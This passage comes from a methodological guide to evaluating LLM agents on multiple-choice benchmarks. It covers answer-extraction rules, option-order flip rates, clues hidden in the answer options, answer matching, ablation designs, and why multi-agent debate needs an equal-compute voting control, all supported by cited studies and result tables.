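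log P(option) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the option's i-th token, given the question and the tokens before it. C has the highest total and is about 20 times as probable as D, so the item scores 1. But the total puts long options at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Length normalisation compensates for this by dividing the sum by n, the number of tokens. In this case it changes the model's choice to D, and the item scores 0 again. On another item, normalisation could just as easily turn a wrong choice into a right one.

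The remaining method lets the model write freely, then extracts an answer from the text. In Molfese and colleagues' example, the model wrote about low rainfall and concluded that the most probable answer "may be C". A human reader and a language model trained to extract answers both took this as C, but a program that searched for fixed patterns found no answer. A had the highest probability of the answer letters, and when the prompt required only an answer in a fixed format, the model replied D.

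Evaluators used to score each option separately. According to Balepur and colleagues, Robinson and Wingate showed in 2023 that prompts containing all the options were easy to score and closer to how people take tests. Separate scoring also fails on options that refer to other options. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested a related method in which the model sees one option at a time and rates it from 0 to 100. On 78 MMLU questions with an option such as "all of the above", each of the four models they tested scored 12 to 23 points lower with this method than with ordinary prompting.

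### Why agents need answer extraction

The probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters right after a prompt show what it would answer immediately. An agent answers after it has reasoned, searched the web or read a critic's objections, and these steps cannot change probabilities recorded before them. If a researcher used those probabilities to measure the critic's effect, the result would be exactly zero on every item.

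The researcher could compare the letter probabilities after the agent has finished. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, did something similar with models that have no built-in reasoning. The model reasoned about the question first, then saw the options and gave a single letter. Reasoning models can't do this because they always write out their reasoning before they answer. The method also requires token probabilities, which hosted models don't always provide. Hanna and Feng lacked full access to them, so they counted votes where an earlier method had averaged probabilities.

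Even when the probabilities are available, they may not match the answer the agent would have given a user, so an agent's score should normally come from its final text.

### Rules for extracting the answer

The researcher first has to choose an output format. Molfese and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for "Answer:" followed by a letter. Raman and colleagues asked for the answer inside a LaTeX box command, and their program searched for "answer:" if it found no box. Preet and colleagues required a JSON object with one field for the answer. If the object was malformed, their program tried to repair it. If the repair failed, the program asked the model again with a note about the problem, and it counted the item as wrong only after the third attempt failed.

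An output can contain several answers in the required format, so the rule also has to specify which one counts. Preet and colleagues used the last. They found that using the first instead would have changed the measured accuracy of Self-Analogical prompting by more than 30 points, and that of every other prompting technique by at most 0.2 points. Self-Analogical prompting tells the model to write and solve similar practice questions before answering the real one, so the first JSON object in the output is often the answer to a practice question.

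A drop of 30 points would have reversed the finding about Self-Analogical prompting. When answers were extracted from the last object, it had the highest average of the eight techniques on models that weren't using built-in reasoning, 4.7 points above direct prompting. If answers had been extracted from the first object, it would have been more than 25 points below direct prompting. Both rules apply identically to every technique, so using the same extraction rule for both configurations is not enough to make a comparison fair.

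An agent with a critic has the same problem because its transcript contains a draft answer and a final answer. In the invented example from the first section, a program that read the first answer in the transcript would score the draft. It would report 125 correct answers for both configurations, instead of 125 and 131, and the critic would seem to have no effect. Reading the last answer can also fail if the transcript ends with the critic's comments. Reading only the agent's final message is safer.

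Unreadable answers can also distort the comparison. If the critic makes the agent's replies longer and more hesitant, the program may fail to find the answer in six correct replies, which would erase the critic's gain. A limit on output length has a similar effect. Molfese and colleagues stopped generation at 512 tokens, and an agent with a component that encourages longer reasoning is more likely to reach such a limit before stating its answer.

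Hanna and Feng report two accuracies to make this problem visible. End-to-end accuracy counts unreadable answers as wrong, while conditional accuracy leaves them out. The two were nearly identical for most of their methods, but a few produced many unreadable answers and a large gap. End-to-end accuracy is the better main result because an agent that doesn't give a usable answer has failed at the task. Conditional accuracy can be misleadingly high if the unreadable answers are mostly to hard questions, since those questions are then excluded. But a large gap between the two suggests that a component may have changed the format of the answers more than their content. For a safety critic, the researcher should also count refusals separately from formatting failures, because only refusals show that the critic was overcautious.

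### How well the methods agree with human readers

Molfese and colleagues measured how often automatic scoring extracts the same answer as a human reader. They ran eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, the checked MMLU questions, using four kinds of prompt. Four people then read a balanced sample of 1,000 responses and recorded the option each response chose or marked it as having no valid answer. The table gives agreement with the human readers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 for perfect agreement. The last row gives the readers' agreement with one another.

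| Method | No instructions on format | Step-by-step reasoning | Required answer format | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Fixed text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Extraction model (xFinder-Llama) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All the methods work well when the prompt controls the format. Step-by-step reasoning is the hardest case for both extraction methods, which is a problem for agent research because most agents reason before answering.

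The extraction errors were large enough to change the conclusion about whether reasoning helps. With fixed text patterns, the eight models averaged 57.6% when the prompt asked for reasoning and 57.7% when it required a short answer in a set format, so reasoning appeared not to help. With the extraction model, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%, a gain of 2.3 points for reasoning. The patterns had found no answer in 8.2% of the responses with reasoning, compared with 0.6% of the short answers.

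Extraction models also make mistakes. One response correctly explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers marked such responses as invalid, but xFinder usually accepted the final letter. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses with such contradictions, and xFinder-Llama flagged only 1.9% of them. It also tended to solve the question itself. When given deliberately ambiguous responses to ARC questions, it supplied a letter for up to 68% of them, and more than 80% of those letters were correct. Such an extractor can raise an agent's score by answering questions that the agent left open.

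A practical compromise is to let the agent reason freely and require a fixed format only for the final line. Larger models probably follow such instructions better than the small models in this study, although Molfese and colleagues expected larger models to show similar trends. A researcher can check the extraction with little effort by reading a sample of responses from each configuration and every response in which the program found no answer.

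### The order of the options

Even a correctly extracted answer may depend on the order in which the options appear. To measure this, the researcher asks each question once per rotation of its options. A four-option question appears with the options in the order 1-2-3-4, then 4-1-2-3 and so on, until every option has been in every position. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes between rotations. Choices are compared by content rather than by letter, so a model that answers "A" in all four rotations has chosen four different options.

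Hanna and Feng measured the flip rate in August 2026 on 1,140 MMLU questions and the full test portion of ARC's Challenge Set:

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

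None of these was a frontier model in 2026, and stronger models should flip less. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studied 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a question whose answer flips must produce at least one wrong answer. With K options and an average accuracy of A over all rotations, the flip rate can't exceed K(1 − A). A model with 98% accuracy on four-option questions can therefore flip on at most 8% of them.

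A model can flip often without favouring a particular letter, in which case its total accuracy hardly depends on where the correct options are. Hanna and Feng measure any such preference with RStd, a statistic from 2024. They calculate the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct option is at A, at B and so on, then take the standard deviation of those accuracies. On MMLU, asking Llama to reason reduced RStd from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but the flip rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.3%.

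Ok and colleagues showed in October 2026 how flipping and favouritism combine. A question with a stable answer contributes equally to every letter over a full set of rotations, because the chosen option visits each position once. Only the flipping questions can make the overall letter counts uneven. If F is the flip rate and g is the distribution of the flipping questions' answers over the letters, then each letter's share of all answers is

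(1 − F)/K + F·g.

Subtracting 1/K, the even share, leaves F(g − 1/K). The standard deviation of the letter shares is therefore F times the standard deviation of g, which Ok and colleagues call the positional skew. Two very different models can have the same overall bias. Suppose one flips on 40% of four-option questions and splits those answers 30–25–25–20 among the letters, while another flips on only 10% but splits them 45–25–25–5. The standard deviation of the letter shares is 1.4 points for both models.

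Researchers have tried to correct these effects since 2023. According to Ok and colleagues' review, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that models change their answers when they are unsure between the leading options and favour certain positions. They improved accuracy by taking a majority vote over several orderings of the options. Zheng and colleagues traced much of the problem to a preference for certain letters. Their method, PriDe, estimates this preference from a few questions and divides it out of the letter probabilities on the others. Alzahrani and colleagues showed that reordering the options could change how models rank on a leaderboard.

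These corrections had different effects in Ok and colleagues' 2026 tests. Dividing out the letter preference roughly halved the range in accuracy across positions of the correct option but removed almost no flips. Asking each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplying each option's two probabilities, narrowed the range by a similar amount and removed about a third of the flips. However, some of those questions became stable only because the model now chose the same wrong option every time. Applying both corrections reduced the range and the flips further.

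Most of these corrections use letter probabilities, so they don't suit an agent that writes its answer. Majority voting over rotations works with written answers. When Hanna and Feng combined it with reasoning, it had the highest accuracy in seven of their eight pairs of model and benchmark. But it needs four runs per question, and it changes the agent because the vote itself can improve accuracy. A researcher who only wants to remove the effect of option order can run both configurations in every rotation and average their scores without a vote.

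In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter scoring rule. They make 26 versions of each five-option question by reordering options, removing some distractors and replacing others with "none of the above", then count only the questions a model gets right in every version. On medical questions, GPT-4o scored at least ten points lower under this rule. MedLlama3, a small medical model whose ordinary score was close to GPT-4o's, scored more than 50 points lower. The rule detects correct answers that change when the options do, but a model that answers 25 of the 26 versions correctly gets no credit for the question, so the strict score probably understates models' knowledge.

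### How the options give answers away

Options also help a model that can't answer the question without them. It can work backwards from each option, rule out implausible ones, or notice that its own result is missing from the list and try again. Raman and colleagues measured how much options help by testing 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. They also varied whether the model saw the options before or after reasoning.

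Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before they reasoned than when they had to answer in free text. Reasoning models gained the most. Lucky guesses can't explain all of this. Raman and colleagues subtract the expected benefit of guessing to get what they call exploitation:

E = (M − 1/k) − T(k − 1)/k,

where M is accuracy with options, T is accuracy in free text and k is the number of options. Rearranged, this is M − [T + (1 − T)/k], and the expression in square brackets is the know-or-guess formula from the first section, with T as the share of known answers. A model with 60% in free text should reach 70% on four-option questions by guessing whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it reaches 90%, E is 20 points.

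Not all of E is exploitation, because partial knowledge and recognition also raise it, as they do for human examinees. Raman and colleagues graded free text with a strict program that checks for matching numbers or formulas, and it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form or with too many digits. Some of the 30 to 40 points may therefore come from the grader. Among the questions that reasoning models got right only when given options, they chose the option closest to their own wrong result about 23% of the time, so this strategy explains only a minority of those correct answers.

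The clearest evidence that the options contain clues comes from tests that hide the question. Given only the options, the best model, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above random guessing. ARC, HellaSwag and the two-option benchmark PIQA were the easiest to guess, and all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA.

Raman and colleagues then replaced one option in each item with a statement that no other option is correct. The replacement was the right answer in one of every k items. On the options-only test, this reduced the lead of reasoning models over other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. Part of the reduction occurred because the reasoning models treated items as trick questions and chose the replacement 56% of the time, although it was correct in only 25% of items. So "none of the above" removes some clues but adds a distraction that affects some models more than others.

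Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, looked for clues more aggressively. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without ever seeing the question, and tested it on items that it hadn't trained on:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Trained model, options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
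| MMLU-Pro | about 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | about 10% | 34% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50% | 83% |

After correction for chance, the 39% on MMLU becomes about 19%, and the 41% on MMLU-Pro becomes about 34%. The trained model could apparently distinguish GPT-4-Turbo's added distractors from the original answers. The clues therefore exist, but an ordinary agent may not use all of them. Without the special training, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on the MMLU-Pro options.

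The version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 adds that the wrong option a model chooses is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent needs a calculator or a critic should therefore read its reasoning, not just count which distractors it chose.

### Grading answers without options

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the agent is given the question without the options and writes a short answer. A second language model is then given the question, the agent's answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. It doesn't have to know whether the reference answer is true, so its task is easier than grading an answer by solving the problem.

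They compared the grading methods on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check free-text answers reliably. They measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it matched answers against the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3, which is hundreds of times larger, reached 0.98 on the same task but only 0.72 when it judged answers without the reference. The multiple-choice version of the problems reached 0.26, mostly because models got credit for problems they couldn't solve in free text.

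People graded free-text answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions by hand, and grades from recent matching models agreed with theirs about as well as the people's grades agreed with one another. Chandak and colleagues report that matching costs no more than multiple-choice testing and changes the ranking of several models. Matching only works for questions specific enough to have one correct answer, though that answer may be worded in several ways. Any mistakes in the answer key also affect the scores.

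A poor matcher can lower the measured accuracy. Hanna and Feng tried a cheaper program that looked for identical wording and then for similar wording. It sharply reduced accuracy when the model had answered without seeing the options. Its flip rate was still zero, because neither step depended on the order of the options, so a stable score is not necessarily an accurate one.

Another proposal is to keep the options but also grade the explanation. In *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, a 2025 study from Amazon Web Services, Zhang and Nguyen tested 21 models on the 448 GPQA questions and 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. A model got full credit only if it chose the right option, justified it and explained why the other options were wrong. A Claude model compared each explanation with a reference explanation.

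Scores fell by 10 to 26 points on GPQA and by 9 to 45 points on the cloud questions. On one chemistry question, a model derived the wrong product of a reaction but happened to count the right number of oxygen atoms. Llama 3.3 70B and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar ordinary scores on GPQA, but Llama lost 26 points and Claude lost 14.

Not all of these drops come from lucky answers, because a model can have a sound reason for choosing C and still explain badly why B is wrong, in which case the rule denies it credit. The judge, a Claude model, may also have given higher scores to explanations like its own, since the newer Claude Sonnet models had the smallest losses on both tests. But two of the smaller Claude models had the second and third largest losses on GPQA.

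### Does a shared flaw cancel out?

Researchers have drawn different conclusions about the format from these results. Balepur and colleagues argue that choosing an answer and producing one are separate skills, and that most users need the second. They propose having models write short answers without options or explain their choices, but still consider multiple choice useful for testing comprehension and the ability to judge given answers. Chandak and colleagues want the field to move to answer matching. Zhang and Nguyen consider multiple choice still useful if the explanations count toward the score. Fraunhofer IIS's *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training* defends it more narrowly, as an inexpensive, approximate sign of whether a model is improving during training.

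A researcher who compares two configurations of one agent can also defend the comparison on the grounds that both configurations see the same options in the same order and the same program scores them. If the options inflate both scores by ten points, the difference between the scores should still be correct.

A small extension of the know-or-guess formula can test this argument. Let p be the share of questions that an agent can answer without options, and let c be the chance that it picks the keyed option on the others by using clues or luck. Then

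accuracy = p + (1 − p)c.

If a component raises p by d and leaves c unchanged, the measured gain is d(1 − c), so the flaw doesn't cancel completely even in this favourable case. With blind guessing among four options, a true gain of four points appears as three. If the agent is good at using the options and c is 0.6, the same gain appears as 1.6. The measured gain still has the right sign, but detecting it takes more questions.

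The defence fails when the component changes c. Suppose an agent can answer half the questions without options, and adding a critic that rejects implausible options raises c from 0.4 to 0.5. Accuracy rises by five points, although the agent can't answer any more questions without options. A persona that tells the model to act as an expert exam-taker might have the same effect. Any component that makes the model reason longer with the options in view might too, since the reasoning models in Raman and colleagues' study benefited most from seeing the options.

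Hanna and Feng tested the effect of asking for reasoning on MMLU in two formats, which allows a rough check. In one, the model saw the options from the start. In the other, it first wrote an answer without them, and a language model then matched that answer to an option. For GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning added 7.3 points with the options in view and 4.2 points without them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 6.5 and 0.3 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was slightly larger without the options, at 1.8 points compared with 1.0. The estimates are uncertain, and matching errors may have hidden some of the benefit in the second format. But for two of the three models, the measured gain from reasoning depended heavily on whether the options were visible.

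The defence also fails when a component changes how the agent writes its answer, as Self-Analogical prompting did in ReasonLab. It is strongest for a component that supplies knowledge without handling the options or the final answer, such as a reference tool that receives only the question.

When a critic reads the options, the researcher can repeat the comparison on questions without options and grade the answers by matching. If the gain remains, clues in the options are unlikely to explain it. Many questions can't be converted because they refer to their own options with phrases such as "which of the following". Raman and colleagues removed such questions and those that weren't complete sentences, which left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, still far more than the 200 in the critic example.

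## Designing a fair comparison between two configurations

An agent with a critic can score higher than one without, even if none of the critic's objections are useful. The critic's instructions may explain the task better than the original prompt did, or the agent may benefit from answering twice. A fair comparison keeps everything except the critic the same. Where that is impossible, the researcher adds a control, which is an extra configuration that includes the other possible cause, such as a second attempt, but has no critic.

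### What to hold fixed

Both configurations need to use the same dated version of the same model, with the same settings. Companies can update a hosted model without changing its name, so if a researcher runs the baseline in March and the critic in September, an update may explain the difference. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, give exact version names such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 for this reason. Settings can matter as much as the version. In ReasonLab, changing only a reasoning setting changed GPT-5.4's score by nearly 13 points.

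Both configurations must answer the same items. The program should count unreadable answers as wrong for both, because dropping those items could leave one configuration with an easier test.

The prompts should give both configurations the same information about the task. Huang and colleagues reran an experiment in which a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after giving itself feedback and revising. But the first prompt did not clearly ask for all the concepts. When they added that requirement, the model covered 81.8% without feedback, and revising lowered the figure to 75.1%.

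A weak prompt can also make the component look less useful than it is. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five methods in which several copies of a model discuss a question. With GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, the original debate method scored 74.7%, compared with 65.3% for the bare question and 80.7% for a single call that added "Let's think step by step". The debate prompts didn't explicitly ask for step-by-step reasoning, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the discussion.

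If only one configuration has a tool, the tool may be responsible for any gain it shows. AgentVerse, one of the five methods, scored about 85% on a programming test, compared with 78% for step-by-step prompting. Zhang and colleagues point out that AgentVerse also ran the programs and showed the agents the results, which most debate methods don't do.

Both configurations should also have the same token limit and the same rule for extracting answers. Equal settings can still favour one configuration, as the previous section showed, so the token limit should be high enough that no reply reaches it, and the researcher should count any that do.

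Finally, both configurations should get the same number of attempts. GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. Huang and colleagues then repeated a procedure from earlier research, in which a program compared each answer with the key and let the model try again, up to twice, if it was wrong. Accuracy rose to 89.7%, but the extra attempts alone could explain most of that gain. A model that crossed out each rejected option and guessed blindly among the rest would fix half of its mistakes in two more attempts and reach 87.9%. When GPT-3.5 had to review its answers without help from the key, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round because the model abandoned many correct answers.

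### Removing one component or testing every combination

In an ablation, the researcher removes one component and measures the change. Doing this for each component of a five-component agent takes six runs, one with the complete agent and five with a different component missing each time. Testing every combination takes 32 runs, and each further component doubles the number.

The longer test is useful because the effect of a component can depend on which others are present. Liu calls it cross-component interference when adding a component to a working agent lowers its score. His main test used HotpotQA, which is not multiple-choice: its questions require facts from more than one document, and the answers are free text. Liu scored them with F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Llama-3.1-8B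 averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, over ten seeds (repeated runs with different random choices) of 100 questions each.

Liu tested all 32 combinations with a single seed, and the results show how an ablation can mislead. The table gives the F1 score with and without the structured-reasoning format, which tells the model to reason step by step.

| Other components present | Without structured reasoning | With structured reasoning |
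|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.217 |
| Tools, planning, reflection | 0.160 | 0.254 |
| Tools, planning, reflection, memory | 0.142 | 0.210 |

Removing structured reasoning from the complete agent would lower the score by 0.068, so a researcher who ran that comparison would keep structured reasoning. A researcher who instead started with tools and added structured reasoning would see the score fall by 0.067 and leave it out.

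Some of this reversal may be chance, since each score comes from only 100 questions. Over the ten seeds, adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score by only 0.018, a difference too small to tell from noise. The best of 32 scores also tends to be inflated by luck, and the score for tools alone fell from 0.284 in the single seed to 0.233 over ten.

Testing every combination also gives a steadier estimate of a component's average effect. The 16 configurations with planning averaged 0.107 and the 16 without it averaged 0.140, so planning lowered the average score. Each average uses 1,600 answers, while a single ablation compares two sets of 100.

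A researcher can reduce the number of runs to 12 by testing only the bare agent, the complete agent, five versions that each add one component to the bare agent, and five that each remove one component from the complete agent. If a component helps the bare agent but hurts the complete one, or the reverse, the researcher can then test every combination of that component and those likely to interact with it.

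None of these designs can separate the effects of two changes that are combined in one component. In Liu's study, the tool component also included the command for submitting an answer. Agents without it scored between 0.000 and 0.099, and Liu acknowledges that the missing command partly explains these scores. Measuring the value of the tools themselves would require giving every configuration the same way to submit an answer.

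A control can also change more than intended. To test whether the extra text in the prompt lowered the scores, Liu compared real components with meaningless padding of the same length. The padded agents scored 0.031 and 0.024, about as low as agents without tools, which suggests that the padding had replaced the tools as well. A better control would keep the tools and replace only the other components with padding.

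The results also varied by task and model. Llama-3.1-8B solved 22% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems with tools alone, 43% with structured reasoning and reflection added, and 24% with all five components. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 on HotpotQA with tools and 0.398 with all five components. An ablation on a small model is therefore poor evidence about which components a stronger model needs.

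### Why debate needs a voting control

Some components can't be added while the amount of computation stays the same, because they consist of extra model calls. Multi-agent debate is the most closely studied case. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed it as a way to get more accurate answers from existing models. With three agents and three rounds, it works as follows:

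1. Three copies of a model answer the question independently.
2. Each copy reads the full answers of the other two and writes a new answer, which may be the same as before.
3. The copies repeat step 2 once more.
4. The program takes the majority of the three final answers.

Du and colleagues reported that debate between agents did better than single-model methods on six tasks. But the agents write nine answers in total, and a model that writes nine answers can do better than one that answers once, even without any discussion. One such method is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times independently, with some randomness, and the program takes the most common answer.

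As a simplified case, suppose that a model's answers to a question vary between two options, and it picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of three independent answers is then right 64.8% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 73.3% of the time. If the model picks the right option only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and the majority of nine is right 26.7% of the time. So voting helps overall if, on most of the questions where its answers vary, the model picks the right option more often than the wrong one.

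A debate among three agents over three rounds produces nine answers. Comparing it with a single answer, or with a vote over three, would attribute to the discussion gains that come from generating more answers. Under equal compute, where both configurations are allowed the same amount of generation, the debate must be compared with a vote over nine independent samples.

Huang and colleagues made this objection in 2023. They repeated the debate with GPT-3.5 and the original prompts, but used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems instead of the original study's 100. The problems have numerical answers and no multiple-choice options. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

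| Answers generated per problem | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate looks slightly better than voting when voting gets one sample per agent, the comparison Du and colleagues made. When both methods use nine answers, debate scores more than five points lower than voting. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate mainly helps by reaching agreement among several answers, and that counting votes does this better.

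### Debate and voting in 23 open models

A result from one model on one mathematics test may not hold for other models or tests. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the same kind of comparison on 23 open models from eleven families, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. They chose mostly small models because these still had room to improve on the benchmarks. Each configuration answered the same 100 questions per task, or wrote the same 40 biographies in a free-text task. The table gives average accuracies on the multiple-choice tests.

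| Benchmark | One agent | Debate, 3 agents × 3 rounds | Vote over 9 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.5% | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Debate beat the single agent by five to seven points on every test, so a researcher without the voting control would have reported a success. But the vote scored higher than debate on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and CommonsenseQA, although its lead was clear only on CommonsenseQA and was too small to distinguish from chance on the other two. On GSM8K, debate scored 91.2% and the vote 91.0%.

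The measured gain over the single agent may be somewhat overstated. The debating agents read one another's answers, while the single agent was asked to double-check its own, and Huang and colleagues had found that such requests can make a model abandon correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B alone scored 17% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests spoiled or unreadable answers rather than a lack of knowledge. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between debate and voting.

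During debate, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. These numbers don't show that the arguments persuaded anyone. If the majority is right more often than a single agent, an agent that simply copied the majority would also correct more answers than it spoiled.

The timing of the gains fits this explanation. In ten teams made up of different models, average accuracy over four tasks was 84.6% for a vote on the first answers and 87.2% after one exchange. After three more rounds, it was 87.0%.

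The two methods generated nearly the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many when input tokens are included, because each agent rereads the growing discussion in every round. Debate also took 1.6 times as long.

### What personas did

A common suggestion is that debate fails because the copies think too much alike. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by giving each agent a different persona in its instructions. Their 50 personas included a Roman imperial jurist, a forensic pathologist and a Zen master who speaks only in riddles. To choose varied teams, they used numbers from the model's internal state to represent each persona as a direction in space, then picked the three directions that enclosed the largest volume.

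These varied teams scored 75.2% on MMLU and 73.9% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 76.5% and 78.3% for debate without personas. To test whether the differences between personas caused the lower scores, Ferreira and colleagues built ten more teams for each model, ranging from nearly identical personas to very different ones. The most similar personas lowered accuracy the most, by 4.2 points on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA.

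Simply having a persona therefore seems to lower accuracy in small models, and variety among the personas makes up for part of the loss. Without the team of similar personas, the study could not have separated these two effects. The length of the instructions explains little of the loss, since all the descriptions were 11 to 19 words long and some lowered accuracy far more than others.

The penalty was smaller for stronger models. With Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the study, the persona teams beat the nine-sample vote by four points on MMLU and two on CommonsenseQA. This result comes from one model and 100 questions per test, so at most it justifies repeating the experiment with larger models.

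### Two token limits that distorted the comparison

Ferreira and colleagues' results at first looked worse for debate, which trailed voting by an average of 1.84 points across 276 comparisons. The cause was the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. Some reasoning models wrote so much that the discussion filled the window by the last round and left no room for an answer. The program then marked the empty reply wrong.

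This happened with five models that had context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a rerun with about 131,000 tokens, the average deficit shrank to 0.06 points. Qwen3.5-27B's debate score on GPQA rose from 24% to 82%, although neither the model's knowledge nor the quality of the debate had changed.

A second limit, on thinking tokens, had the opposite effect. In the first full test on GPQA Diamond, debate was ahead of voting by 3.2 points. The software should have allowed reasoning models 40,960 thinking tokens, but it failed to recognise eight of the models and stopped them at 4,096. Independent samples often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Debating agents were less affected because they could read their peers' answers in later rounds and finish sooner. When all the models had the full allowance, voting was ahead by 0.6 points, a difference easily explained by chance.

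Both faults came from settings that looked equal for the two methods. Counting empty and cut-off replies in each configuration would reveal these faults, and readers should be wary of debate results reported without that count. Ferreira and colleagues' own MMLU-Pro results may still be partly distorted in this way. Qwen3.5-27B scored 78% alone but 53% with debate, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 72% alone but 61% with voting.

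### The case for multi-agent methods

Critics of debate have mostly tested copies of a single model. Zhang and colleagues agree with the critics about copies. Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, none of the five debate methods they tested significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of cases. They argue that teams of different models are more promising, because one model may contain knowledge that another lacks.

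Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each agent either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B every time it wrote an answer. The original debate method then averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when all agents used GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% when all used Llama. They report a 6.4% gain, which is relative to the average of the two single-model scores and equals 4.6 percentage points.

Beating the average of two models shows little, because a researcher who has both could just use the better one. On MMLU, the mixed team scored 83.5%, but the team of Llama agents scored 84.6%. On MMLU-Pro, the mixed team's 65.0% beat both single-model teams, but voting over samples from GPT-4o-mini alone reached 66.3%. Zhang and colleagues matched the debate methods at about six model calls each, but their main results don't include a vote over samples from both models, which would show whether the discussion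 or the mixture of models produced the gain.

Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4% over four tasks, two of them multiple-choice, and a repeat on other questions gave almost the same gap. However, teams of three strong models did better with debate, by 0.4 points, and one type of five-agent team gained 2.8 points on MMLU. With so many comparisons, a few such exceptions could arise by chance. Mixing models was still often useful, since the vote sometimes beat the team's best member by more than ten points.

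*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for interaction between copies of one model. The study tested 34 configurations, including debate, voting and mixture-of-agents. Its main experiment used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. In mixture-of-agents, several copies answer the question, then each new layer of copies reads the previous layer's answers and writes improved ones, until a final copy combines the results. Each layer reads only the layer before it, so the text doesn't keep growing as it does in debate.

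A single answer scored 64.3%. The best results using up to about 20 times as much computation were 68.7% for voting over ten samples, 70.0% for debate with four agents and two rounds, and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents with five copies and four layers. Asking one model to repeatedly refine its own answer did worse than the single answer.

These results conflict less with those of Ferreira and colleagues than the titles suggest. Wunderlich and colleagues' best debate had two rounds. Ferreira and colleagues used three in their main comparison, but they also found that the second round brought nearly all of the benefit. Debate's 1.3-point lead over voting is small compared with the uncertainty of about three points in each score. It is also the difference between the best of several debate settings and the best of several voting settings on the same 1,000 questions, and choosing the best of many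 settings favours lucky ones.

The case for mixture-of-agents is stronger. It beat voting by 2.7 points and was also among the most efficient methods on a second benchmark, and Ferreira and colleagues didn't test it. But Wunderlich and colleagues used only models without built-in reasoning, and they recommend voting when the budget is at most three times that of a single answer.

They also tested whether a bigger model would be a better use of the money. Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 53% however many agents and rounds it had, while a single answer from the 70B version scored 64.3%. It is therefore also worth comparing an elaborate agent built on a small model with one plain call to a larger model.

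### Samples, tokens, money or time

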